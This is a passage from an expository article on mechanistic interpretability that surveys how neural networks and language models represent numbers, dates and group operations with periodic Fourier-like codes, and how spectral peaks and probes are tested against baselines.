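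$$\text{clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

Several measurements separated the two networks:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
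|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for $a$ and $b$ | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with six principal components of the embeddings | 100% | 91.4% |

The gradients show how a score responds to a small change in each number's embedding, and they should match if the network begins by adding the embeddings. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. Accuracy then dropped to zero at certain differences, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

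A fit of 75% could easily satisfy someone who had only the clock formula in mind. Expanding the absolute value as a Fourier series shows why the clock fits so well:

$$0.64\cos w_k(a+b-c) + 0.21\cos w_k(2a-c) + 0.21\cos w_k(2b-c) + \dots$$

Even for a perfect pizza algorithm, the clock wave accounts for 81% of the power. Nearly all the rest is in waves that depend on only one of the inputs, at twice the original frequency. A one-dimensional spectrum of the embeddings has the same spike at $k$ for both algorithms, but a two-dimensional transform of the logits would show these waves as extra peaks. These peaks also match the false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$ in the networks with one hidden layer, so those networks resemble the pizza more than the clock.

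By this test, Nanda and colleagues' main network is closer to a clock. Waves in $a+b-c$ explain 95% of the variance in its logits, and its large components all involve both numbers. One of their additional networks, trained on 80% of the pairs, is a less clear case. They counted it as using the same algorithm, but the clock formula explains only 63.9% of the variance in its logits.

The fixed-attention network's embeddings also contained three extra circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Zhong and colleagues found that they contribute approximately

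$$-\tfrac12\big(\cos w_k(2a-c) + \cos w_k(2b-c)\big),$$

which has the opposite sign to the pizza's unwanted terms and so helps with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. But on their own these circles gave only 16.7% accuracy, and they had little effect on the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the circles helped early in training and that weight decay later reduced their role. If so, an embedding can still have clear peaks from a mechanism that the network has largely abandoned.

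"The Clock and the Pizza" tests what determines which algorithm a network learns by training many transformers with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. Those closer to fixed attention usually learned the pizza algorithm and those closer to ordinary attention the clock, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to switch to the clock. Some networks appeared to combine both algorithms.

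Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% had them. These figures may understate how common circles are, because the criterion requires each of the first four principal components to be nearly a pure wave. Principal components can mix frequencies of similar strength. Rangamani, for example, found that one singular vector of his embedding matrix combined frequencies 47 and 29. Taking the Fourier transform of the whole embedding along the number axis avoids this mixing. Still, some of the embeddings that Zhong and colleagues plotted lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

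### Permutations and the dispute over group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them and an inverse for each. A harder example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by performing one after another. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and has to predict the result for the other 8,640.

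Permutations have no natural order along a line or circle, so an ordinary Fourier transform doesn't apply. Waves are replaced by representations, which assign each permutation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the rotation by the angle $w_k a$ is such a matrix, and multiplying two rotations applies the trigonometric identities. The representations that can't be split into smaller ones correspond to individual frequencies. $S_5$ has seven of them. One is the sign, which is $+1$ for permutations that take an even number of swaps and $-1$ for those that take an odd number. Another is the standard representation, which uses 4-by-4 matrices.

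In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that networks generalise the clock in this way. The embeddings supply $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the score for $c$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is largest when $c = ab$. For rotations, this sum is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

In one of their networks trained on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations explained 99.9% of the embedding weights and nearly all of the output weights. But the predicted scores explained only 59% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% to 98% for addition modulo 113, and the product matrix $\rho(ab)$ alone explained only 12% of the variance in the hidden activations. The 12% figure is weak evidence against the account, because the corresponding figure for addition modulo 113 was also only 16% to 18%, and the ablations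 by Nanda and colleagues showed that a network can rely on a small part of its hidden activity.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks with one hidden layer on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and found instead that the networks break the task down using subgroups, which are smaller sets of permutations closed under composition. In $S_5$, one subgroup consists of the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place. The other permutations fall into four more sets of 24 according to where they send object 5, and all five sets are called cosets of the subgroup.

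A small example shows how a network can use cosets without multiplying matrices. Suppose each of the five objects has a different number $f$, and let $ab$ mean permutation $b$ followed by permutation $a$. Suppose also that a unit's input is $f$ of the object that $b$ sends 5 to, minus $f$ of the object that $a$ sends to 2. This input is zero exactly when the two objects are the same, which means that $ab$ sends 5 to 2. Two ReLU units with opposite signs can detect this, and enough such tests identify the whole permutation $ab$.

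Both accounts can produce the same spectrum. Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends object 5 has all its power, apart from the constant, in the standard representation. Weights arranged by cosets therefore look just as concentrated as weights that encode the matrices $\rho(g)$. The individual weights can distinguish the two accounts even when the power in each representation is the same. In the coset example, a unit's weights for $b$ take only five different values over the 120 permutations, while a general combination of the entries of $\rho(b)$ can take many more.

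*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the internal structure, and proposes an explanation that combines them. It tests this explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy with less computation than checking all 14,400 pairs, which would give the accuracy directly. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proven bound will be far below the real accuracy.

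The method gave useful limits for a large share of the networks, which supports the proposed algorithm more strongly than a good fit to the weights does. It failed for others, many of which did not follow that algorithm even though they had trained on the same task.

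## Periodic codes for numbers and dates in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely calls for modular arithmetic, yet their activations for numbers and dates also contain clear periodic patterns. Most of the basic findings date from 2024 and come from models that are small and old by current standards. Later papers reproduced some of these findings on newer models and explained or corrected others. Nearly all this work uses open models, because outsiders can't record the activations of closed ones.

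### Finding the spikes

Taking the Fourier transform of a model's embeddings or activations across a range of numbers, as Fu and colleagues did for 0 to 999, is simplest when each number is a single token. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has a single token for each number up to 361, and Llama 3.1 8B has one for each number up to 999.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) applied the method to GPT-J's first layer with 360 numbers and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. When one more number was added, the peak at period 2 disappeared. Leakage probably explains much of this. A wave of period 2 completes exactly 180 cycles over 360 numbers but 180.5 over 361. That extra half cycle is the worst case for leakage and reduces the wave's largest coefficient to 64% of its original height. A wave of period 10 completes 36.1 cycles over 361 numbers, and its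 largest coefficient stays at 98%.

Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can have power only at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Peaks at 2 and 5 therefore don't prove that a model represents evenness or remainders modulo 5 separately from the last digit.

### Magnitude and remainder in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied how different parts of a model contribute to adding numbers. Each of the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module, a small fully connected network that processes one token at a time. Both modules add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and an output matrix turns the final total into a score for every token. Applying this matrix to one module's output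 shows which answers get the highest scores from that module.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model to add two numbers of up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. They then took the Fourier transform of each module's scores across the possible answers. For 15 plus 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 had its largest peaks at periods 5 and 10. Across all test problems, both kinds of module had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the last 15 layers, but only the MLPs had strong low frequencies.

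To test what these frequencies do, they filtered low or high frequencies out of the modules' outputs. They set the boundary at a period of about 10.4, so all last-digit patterns counted as high-frequency. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Modules filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
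| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The model's errors followed the same division. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention modules, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly supply the approximate size of the answer and the attention modules mainly supply its remainder.

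The evidence is stronger for size than for the remainder. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them after the attention modules have already lost theirs lowers it by another 51. The MLPs therefore also carry information about the remainder, which the model can lose with little effect only if the attention modules still supply it.

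The periodic embeddings came from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights reached 94.44% accuracy, but it had no such frequency peaks and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs with fixed, pretrained number embeddings. The pretrained embeddings therefore help, but the periodic components may not be the only reason, because the embeddings also encode magnitude. Removing only the periodic components would separate the two effects.

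GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar peaks without fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. All of the errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, but their activations were unavailable, and any method that handles digits separately could produce such errors.

### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a formula for the activations themselves. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the residual stream at the first number $a$ as

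$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ contains the fitted coefficients. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles as it advances along a line. Here the formula combines four periods with a single line. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions contribute.

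Period 100 has the weakest support. Over the numbers 0 to 99, it corresponds to the lowest nonzero frequency, where any smooth trend also has power. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of low frequencies and chose period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They also found that its sine overlaps with the linear term.

They tested the formula by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix fitted for $a$, and measured how much the score of the correct answer to $a+b$ rose. As a reference, they copied in the whole activation for $a$. They also tried the first nine principal components of the activations and a nine-term polynomial. The percentages below compare each method's effect at its best layer with that of the whole activation.

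| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 113% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the circles without the line reached 82%, so most of the effect comes from the periodic part. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which shows that the nine functions can't fit just any ordering. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But on three tasks the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J's number representations must contain other useful structure.

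The answer also appears as a helix at the last token of the problem. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers' helices to that token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as a version of the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also found that the helix for $a+b$ had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama may use additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

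One of their experiments suggests why a model would need circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, whereas they are 36 degrees apart on a circle of period 10.

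### Digits or waves?

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the code differently. They propose that a model gives each decimal digit its own circle. For each digit $d$, they trained a linear probe to map the activation at the number's last token to the point

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\big),$$

and read the digit from the angle.

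The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. From the fourth layer onwards, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. Probes for digits in other bases were usually right no more than 20% of the time. A probe that represented the whole value on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

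Levy and Geva's intervention gave weaker results. They reversed the two directions of a digit's circle in Llama, which should add 5 to that digit, and asked the model to add zero to the number. The output was exactly as intended in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close in about half. They also had to amplify the reversed component 19-fold, the largest factor at which the model still produced a number. They accept that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

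The two accounts agree on the last digit. A number $a$ and its last digit differ by a multiple of 10, so $\cos(2\pi a/10)$ is the same for both, and the circle for the units digit is the helix's circle of period 10.

The tens digit could distinguish a digit code from a helix. As $a$ increases by 1, the helix's circle of period 100 turns 3.6 degrees, while the digit code for the tens stays still except at every tenth number, where it jumps 36 degrees. But 96.8% of the digit code's Fourier power over 0 to 99 is at period 100, so a helix would fit it very well.

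A digit probe would also succeed on a helix. If the probe centres each group of ten numbers on the right angle, no number is more than 16.2 degrees off, and rounding gives the correct digit for any error under 18 degrees. So neither the helix's good fit nor the digit probe's high accuracy shows which code the model has.

Two more specific tests can help distinguish a digit code from a smooth circular one. A digit code's spectrum has small extra peaks at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, each with roughly 1% of the power, which a smooth circle lacks. If the code is smooth, a probe's mistakes on the tens digit should cluster at numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to where the tens digit changes.

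The larger disagreement is about whether models work with a number's overall value. Levy and Geva argue that they don't, because errors in long sums usually affect a single digit, often not the last. But the helix includes a line, and GPT-2-XL needs its low frequencies, which may mean that models do represent magnitude. These findings are compatible if the value is present but too imprecise for exact arithmetic, as the straight-line experiment suggests.

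Several newer models have similar codes. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes built from sines and cosines to recover exact values from number embeddings with very high accuracy. Most of the models it surveyed had wave-like embeddings with a few strong frequencies. OLMo 2 32B was the exception, and the sinusoidal probe also did poorly on it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested sinusoidal probes on every layer of six models from three families, and they worked well throughout. These results support a wave-like code in the hidden layers as well as the embeddings, but they don't show whether later layers use that code.

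### Weekdays and months

Weekdays and months repeat, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of both without looking for them specifically. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group, as did the months in another.

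A circle of days or months is a wave with one cycle per week or year. A power spectrum doesn't help much to find it, because the seven days of the week give only three frequencies above zero, too few for a peak to stand out from its neighbours. Researchers use principal components and probes instead.

Engels and colleagues then gave the models problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

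| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't solve the problems. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's or month's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

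This shows that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they add on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B, which also represents months on a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12, and then converts 14 to February. The model may therefore use the circle to identify the month as August, and a general-purpose mechanism to do the addition.

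Researchers also disagree about whether the circle represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues took it as a sign of continuous time that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but argue against this interpretation. They found that clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

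They also tested whether a weekday's position between two days affects the time a model predicts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day, which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

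Expressions of doubt between two days moved the activation along the line from one of those days towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They found the same stepped pattern in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The evidence favours seven separate states, but weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

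### Why text produces waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to how often words appear near each other. The paper proves its results for word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from nearby words, and then compares the predictions with language models.

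1. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. Define their association as approximately
$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$
which is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict.
2. Training such a model is approximately equivalent to finding the leading eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of every word's embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.
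3. Suppose that the association between two months depends only on the time between them, so that March and May are as closely associated as September and November.
4. The months' part of $M$ then has the same structure as the neural tangent kernel's matrix for inputs evenly spaced around a circle, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines around the year. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of the association at $k$ cycles per year.
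5. Each frequency therefore places the months on a circle with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. If association falls steadily with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and the first two principal components show the months in calendar order.

In a small example with four seasons, each season has association 3 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. The constant component has eigenvalue $3+1+0+1=5$ and disappears when we subtract the mean. The sine and cosine with one cycle per year both have eigenvalue 3, and the alternation between neighbouring seasons has eigenvalue $3-1+0-1=1$. The two strongest remaining directions therefore place the seasons at the corners of a square, in order. The alternation is a weaker third direction that puts neighbouring seasons on opposite sides of the square's plane.

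This preference for low frequencies comes from the text, not from spectral bias. The derivation does not require the model to fit low frequencies first.

Historical years don't wrap around, so their components don't complete a whole number of cycles, and the first two form an open arc. For places, the waves spread over two dimensions, and the leading components vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues checked the predictions on embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Association fell roughly exponentially with the time between months or years, and the embeddings had the predicted shapes. The representations in a large language model also matched the predictions well. So did those for the 48 contiguous US states, even though the states' uneven spacing breaks the exact wave pattern.

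The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year or a latitude from a model's activations. A straight line is a sum of waves, with the slow ones contributing most. Over one full cycle, the first sine accounts for 61% of the line's variance and the first five for 89%, so a probe can recover a position fairly well from the slow components alone. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ components the squared error falls at least as fast as about $1/r$ along a line and $1/\sqrt{r}$ on a map. In their tests on Wikipedia embeddings of years, the error followed the predicted rate. Probes can do better still on open-ended sequences, because the slowest wave there can be close to half a cycle, which is almost straight over much of its length. A probe can therefore read the year even if the model has no dedicated direction for years.

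The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from a table covering 25,000 words. The months' associations with other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. In the researchers' model, the eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries that connect months has little effect when there are many such words. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months restored the order, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

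An association that falls smoothly with distance doesn't explain the spikes for numbers, because it produces strong slow waves but no peak at period 10. If numbers also appear together more often when they differ by 10, 20 or 30, the Fourier transform of the association gains a peak at period 10 and usually at its harmonics. Fu and colleagues found that models can learn usable periodic codes from co-occurrence in text, both with the words around a number and with other numbers nearby, and from training on addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. Distance still doesn't fully explain the associations between numbers, because writers favour round ones. For example, 50 and 60 probably appear together more often than 51 and 61, although both pairs are ten apart.

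## Testing what a spectral peak shows

Writers prefer round numbers, and this habit alone can produce a peak at period 10 in a model's number embeddings. To claim that the model has learned anything more about numbers, an analyst has to compare the peak with suitable baselines first, then use probes and edit the activations.

### Baselines

The usual first baseline is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper runs a similar test on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive,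 and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves much of the information about its input words.

For numbers, this baseline's spectrum depends on the tokenizer. If each number has its own token, an untrained model's embeddings are unrelated to numerical order, so their spectrum is flat apart from noise. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the last token repeats every ten numbers. Activations at that token therefore have peaks at period 10 and its harmonics before training, and a probe can read the last digit from those activations.

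The paper also lists narrower alternatives to a fully random network. An analyst can reinitialise a single block to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained checkpoint to see how early the pattern appeared. Randomly rotating the whole activation space changes neither the power spectrum nor what a linear probe can decode, so it tests only claims about individual units.

Shuffling the order of the inputs gives a chance baseline for a spectrum. For a probe, the analyst shuffles the labels instead, and the resulting score is often higher than the nominal chance level. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studied how language models count strings of identical items, using classifiers trained to read the last digit of the count from the activations. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but shuffled labels gave a limit of 15% to 22%. In the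 second half of the network, classifiers trained on the true labels reached 33% to 42% accuracy in two models and 61% to 85% in three others. Dai and Fan shuffled whole counts instead of single prompts, which matters because prompts with the same count tend to produce similar activations.

Neither baseline rules out an uninteresting cause for a real pattern. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a training text, and the Fourier transform of those counts had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A similar spectrum in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only how common each number is. One way to check is to fit each unit's activations to the logarithm of the counts, subtract the fit, and see whether the peak remains.

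Noise, smooth change over time or space, or small shifts between observations can also produce wave-shaped principal components in data without any oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes this effect, known as phantom oscillations. Phantom oscillations typically come as a series, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower ones explain more of the variance. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn on how methods such as principal component analysis can mislead neuroscientists.

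Historical years fit this description, since the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for them require only that the association between years falls off exponentially with the time between them. A wave in the embeddings of years is therefore no evidence that the model represents a historical cycle. The peak at period 10 for numbers doesn't fit the phantom pattern, because it is stronger than both slower and faster waves.

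A smooth path through activation space can also make a probe for a periodic code succeed. To control for this, Dai and Fan predicted the count $n$ with an ordinary linear regression and computed $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/10)$ from the predicted count. They used the results as a baseline for a probe trained directly on the waves. At the last layer they examined, the probe decoded the period-10 waves in all six models but beat the baseline in only two.

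### Power at a period and separable remainders

Even if a peak at period $T$ passes these comparisons, the numbers don't necessarily fall into groups by their remainder on division by $T$, as Fu and colleagues proved.

Take the numbers from 0 to $N-1$, with $T$ dividing $N$, and let $F_\nu$ be the Fourier coefficient of the embeddings $e(n)$ at frequency $\nu$, with the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ in front. The total power at the harmonics of period $T$ is

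$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2.$$

All numbers in a residue class have the same factor $e^{-2\pi i \ell n/T}$, so these coefficients depend on the embeddings only through the class means $\mu_r$. With $\mu$ for the overall mean, Parseval's theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

The left side is the between-class scatter, which measures how far apart the class means lie. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the means coincide, and no linear classifier can sort every number correctly. A classifier that did so would also put each class's mean in that class, and a single point can't be in $T$ classes. Power at the harmonics is therefore necessary for linear separation.

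Fu and colleagues overstate this half of the theorem when they claim that without such power no linear probe can beat chance. In one counterexample, the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups have a mean of zero, but a classifier that labels negative values even and positive values odd is right for four of the six numbers.

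The other half of the theorem is that no amount of power is sufficient, because numbers within a class may be spread out so widely that the classes overlap. Their construction places each number on a line at

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

For $T = 10$ and $N = 100$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the tens digit. Changing $B$ affects the scatter within each class but not the power at period 10 or its harmonics. Each last digit occurs once with every tens digit, so the term $Bm$ shifts all ten class means by the same amount. The table keeps $A = 1$ and varies $B$.

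| $B$ | Position of 19 | Position of 91 | Power at period 10 | Power at the two neighbouring frequencies | Between-class divided by within-class scatter | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 262 | 0.03 and 0.02 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 262 | 3.2 and 2.2 | 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 19 | 91 | 262 | 321 and 218 | 0.01 | 19% |

With $B = 0.1$, the ten classes form separate clusters. With $B = 1$, the position is the sum of the digits, so 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91 all have the same position. No two numbers with the same digit sum share a last digit, so a classifier can get at most one number right for each sum. There are only 19 possible sums, so no classifier can get more than 19 of the 100 numbers right. Yet the power at period 10 is the same as with $B = 0.1$, about a hundred times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

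With $B = 10$, the position is the number itself. Only a nonlinear classifier could recover the last digit from it. The power at period 10 is still 262, although a straight line has no periodicity. It no longer forms a peak, because it lies between the powers at the two neighbouring frequencies.

The proof strictly concerns power, although the theorem is usually read as a claim about visible peaks. For $T = 10$, the proof requires $B$ to exceed $9A$, and in that range the power at period 10 hardly stands out from its neighbours. The case $A = B = 1$ fills this gap because it has a clear peak, yet its classes cannot be separated.

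Real embeddings have many dimensions, and the scatter can differ between them. Fisher's discriminant, an old statistical measure, is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest within-class variances along any direction, then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\lambda_{\max}} \ \le\ \text{largest ratio}\ \le\ \frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}}.$$

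The two bounds differ by a factor of $(T-1)\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. In the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ was 8,569, so for $T = 10$ the factor is about 77,000. The power spectrum can't narrow this range because it sums power over all dimensions, which loses the directions of both the periodic signal and the scatter.

### The same peaks, different probe results

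To see how often this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They scored their probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 means chance and 100% means perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A kappa of 85.4% for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%. Each probe was tested on numbers it hadn't seen in training. This is essential because the embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training numbers.

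| Representation | $\kappa$ for remainders mod 2 | $\kappa$ for remainders mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network with a linear update) | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |
| Token counts | chance | chance |

All the original representations had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM had more power at the harmonics of 10 than the Transformer, but its Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the token counts, which suggests that its embeddings contained little information about a number besides how common it is. Adding residual connections cut $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ from 8,569 to 1,048 and made the remainders partly readable.

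The token counts are a weak comparison for the probe because they provide only one value per number, which gives the probe little information for separating ten classes. A Transformer trained on altered text is a better comparison. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often each number appeared, and also tried several milder changes.

| Change to the training text | $\kappa$ for remainders mod 10 |
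|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context limited to 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn at random | chance |

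The peaks were nearly identical in every row. The rate at which each number appears was therefore enough to produce them, but not to make the last digit readable. The words around a number contribute a good deal by themselves, since numbers that couldn't interact with one another still gave 45.0%, compared with 29.3% for word2vec on the same text.

The choice of optimiser also affected performance. The Transformer reached 85.4% with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, did slightly better with AdamW. Changing the optimiser hardly altered the spectra of either network.

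In most of these models, probes for remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 scored close to chance. Among existing large models, however, a probe on DeepSeek-V3's embeddings reached 84.4% for mod 7 and 92.0% for mod 9. The theorem requires only some power at the harmonics, not a tall peak, so an analyst who probes only at the tallest peaks may miss readable information.

Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, probes recovered the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they recovered the remainders mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. At least for models trained on arithmetic, the periods clearly come from the base in which the numbers are written.

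When fine-tuned on addition, the Transformer pretrained on normal text learned faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. This doesn't show that readable remainders in particular helped, because the random draws also removed every other clue about numbers, including their size.

### Removing a frequency

To remove exactly one frequency from a layer, let $H_k$ be the ordinary, unscaled Fourier coefficient of the activations $h_n$, with $0 < k < N/2$. The edited activations are

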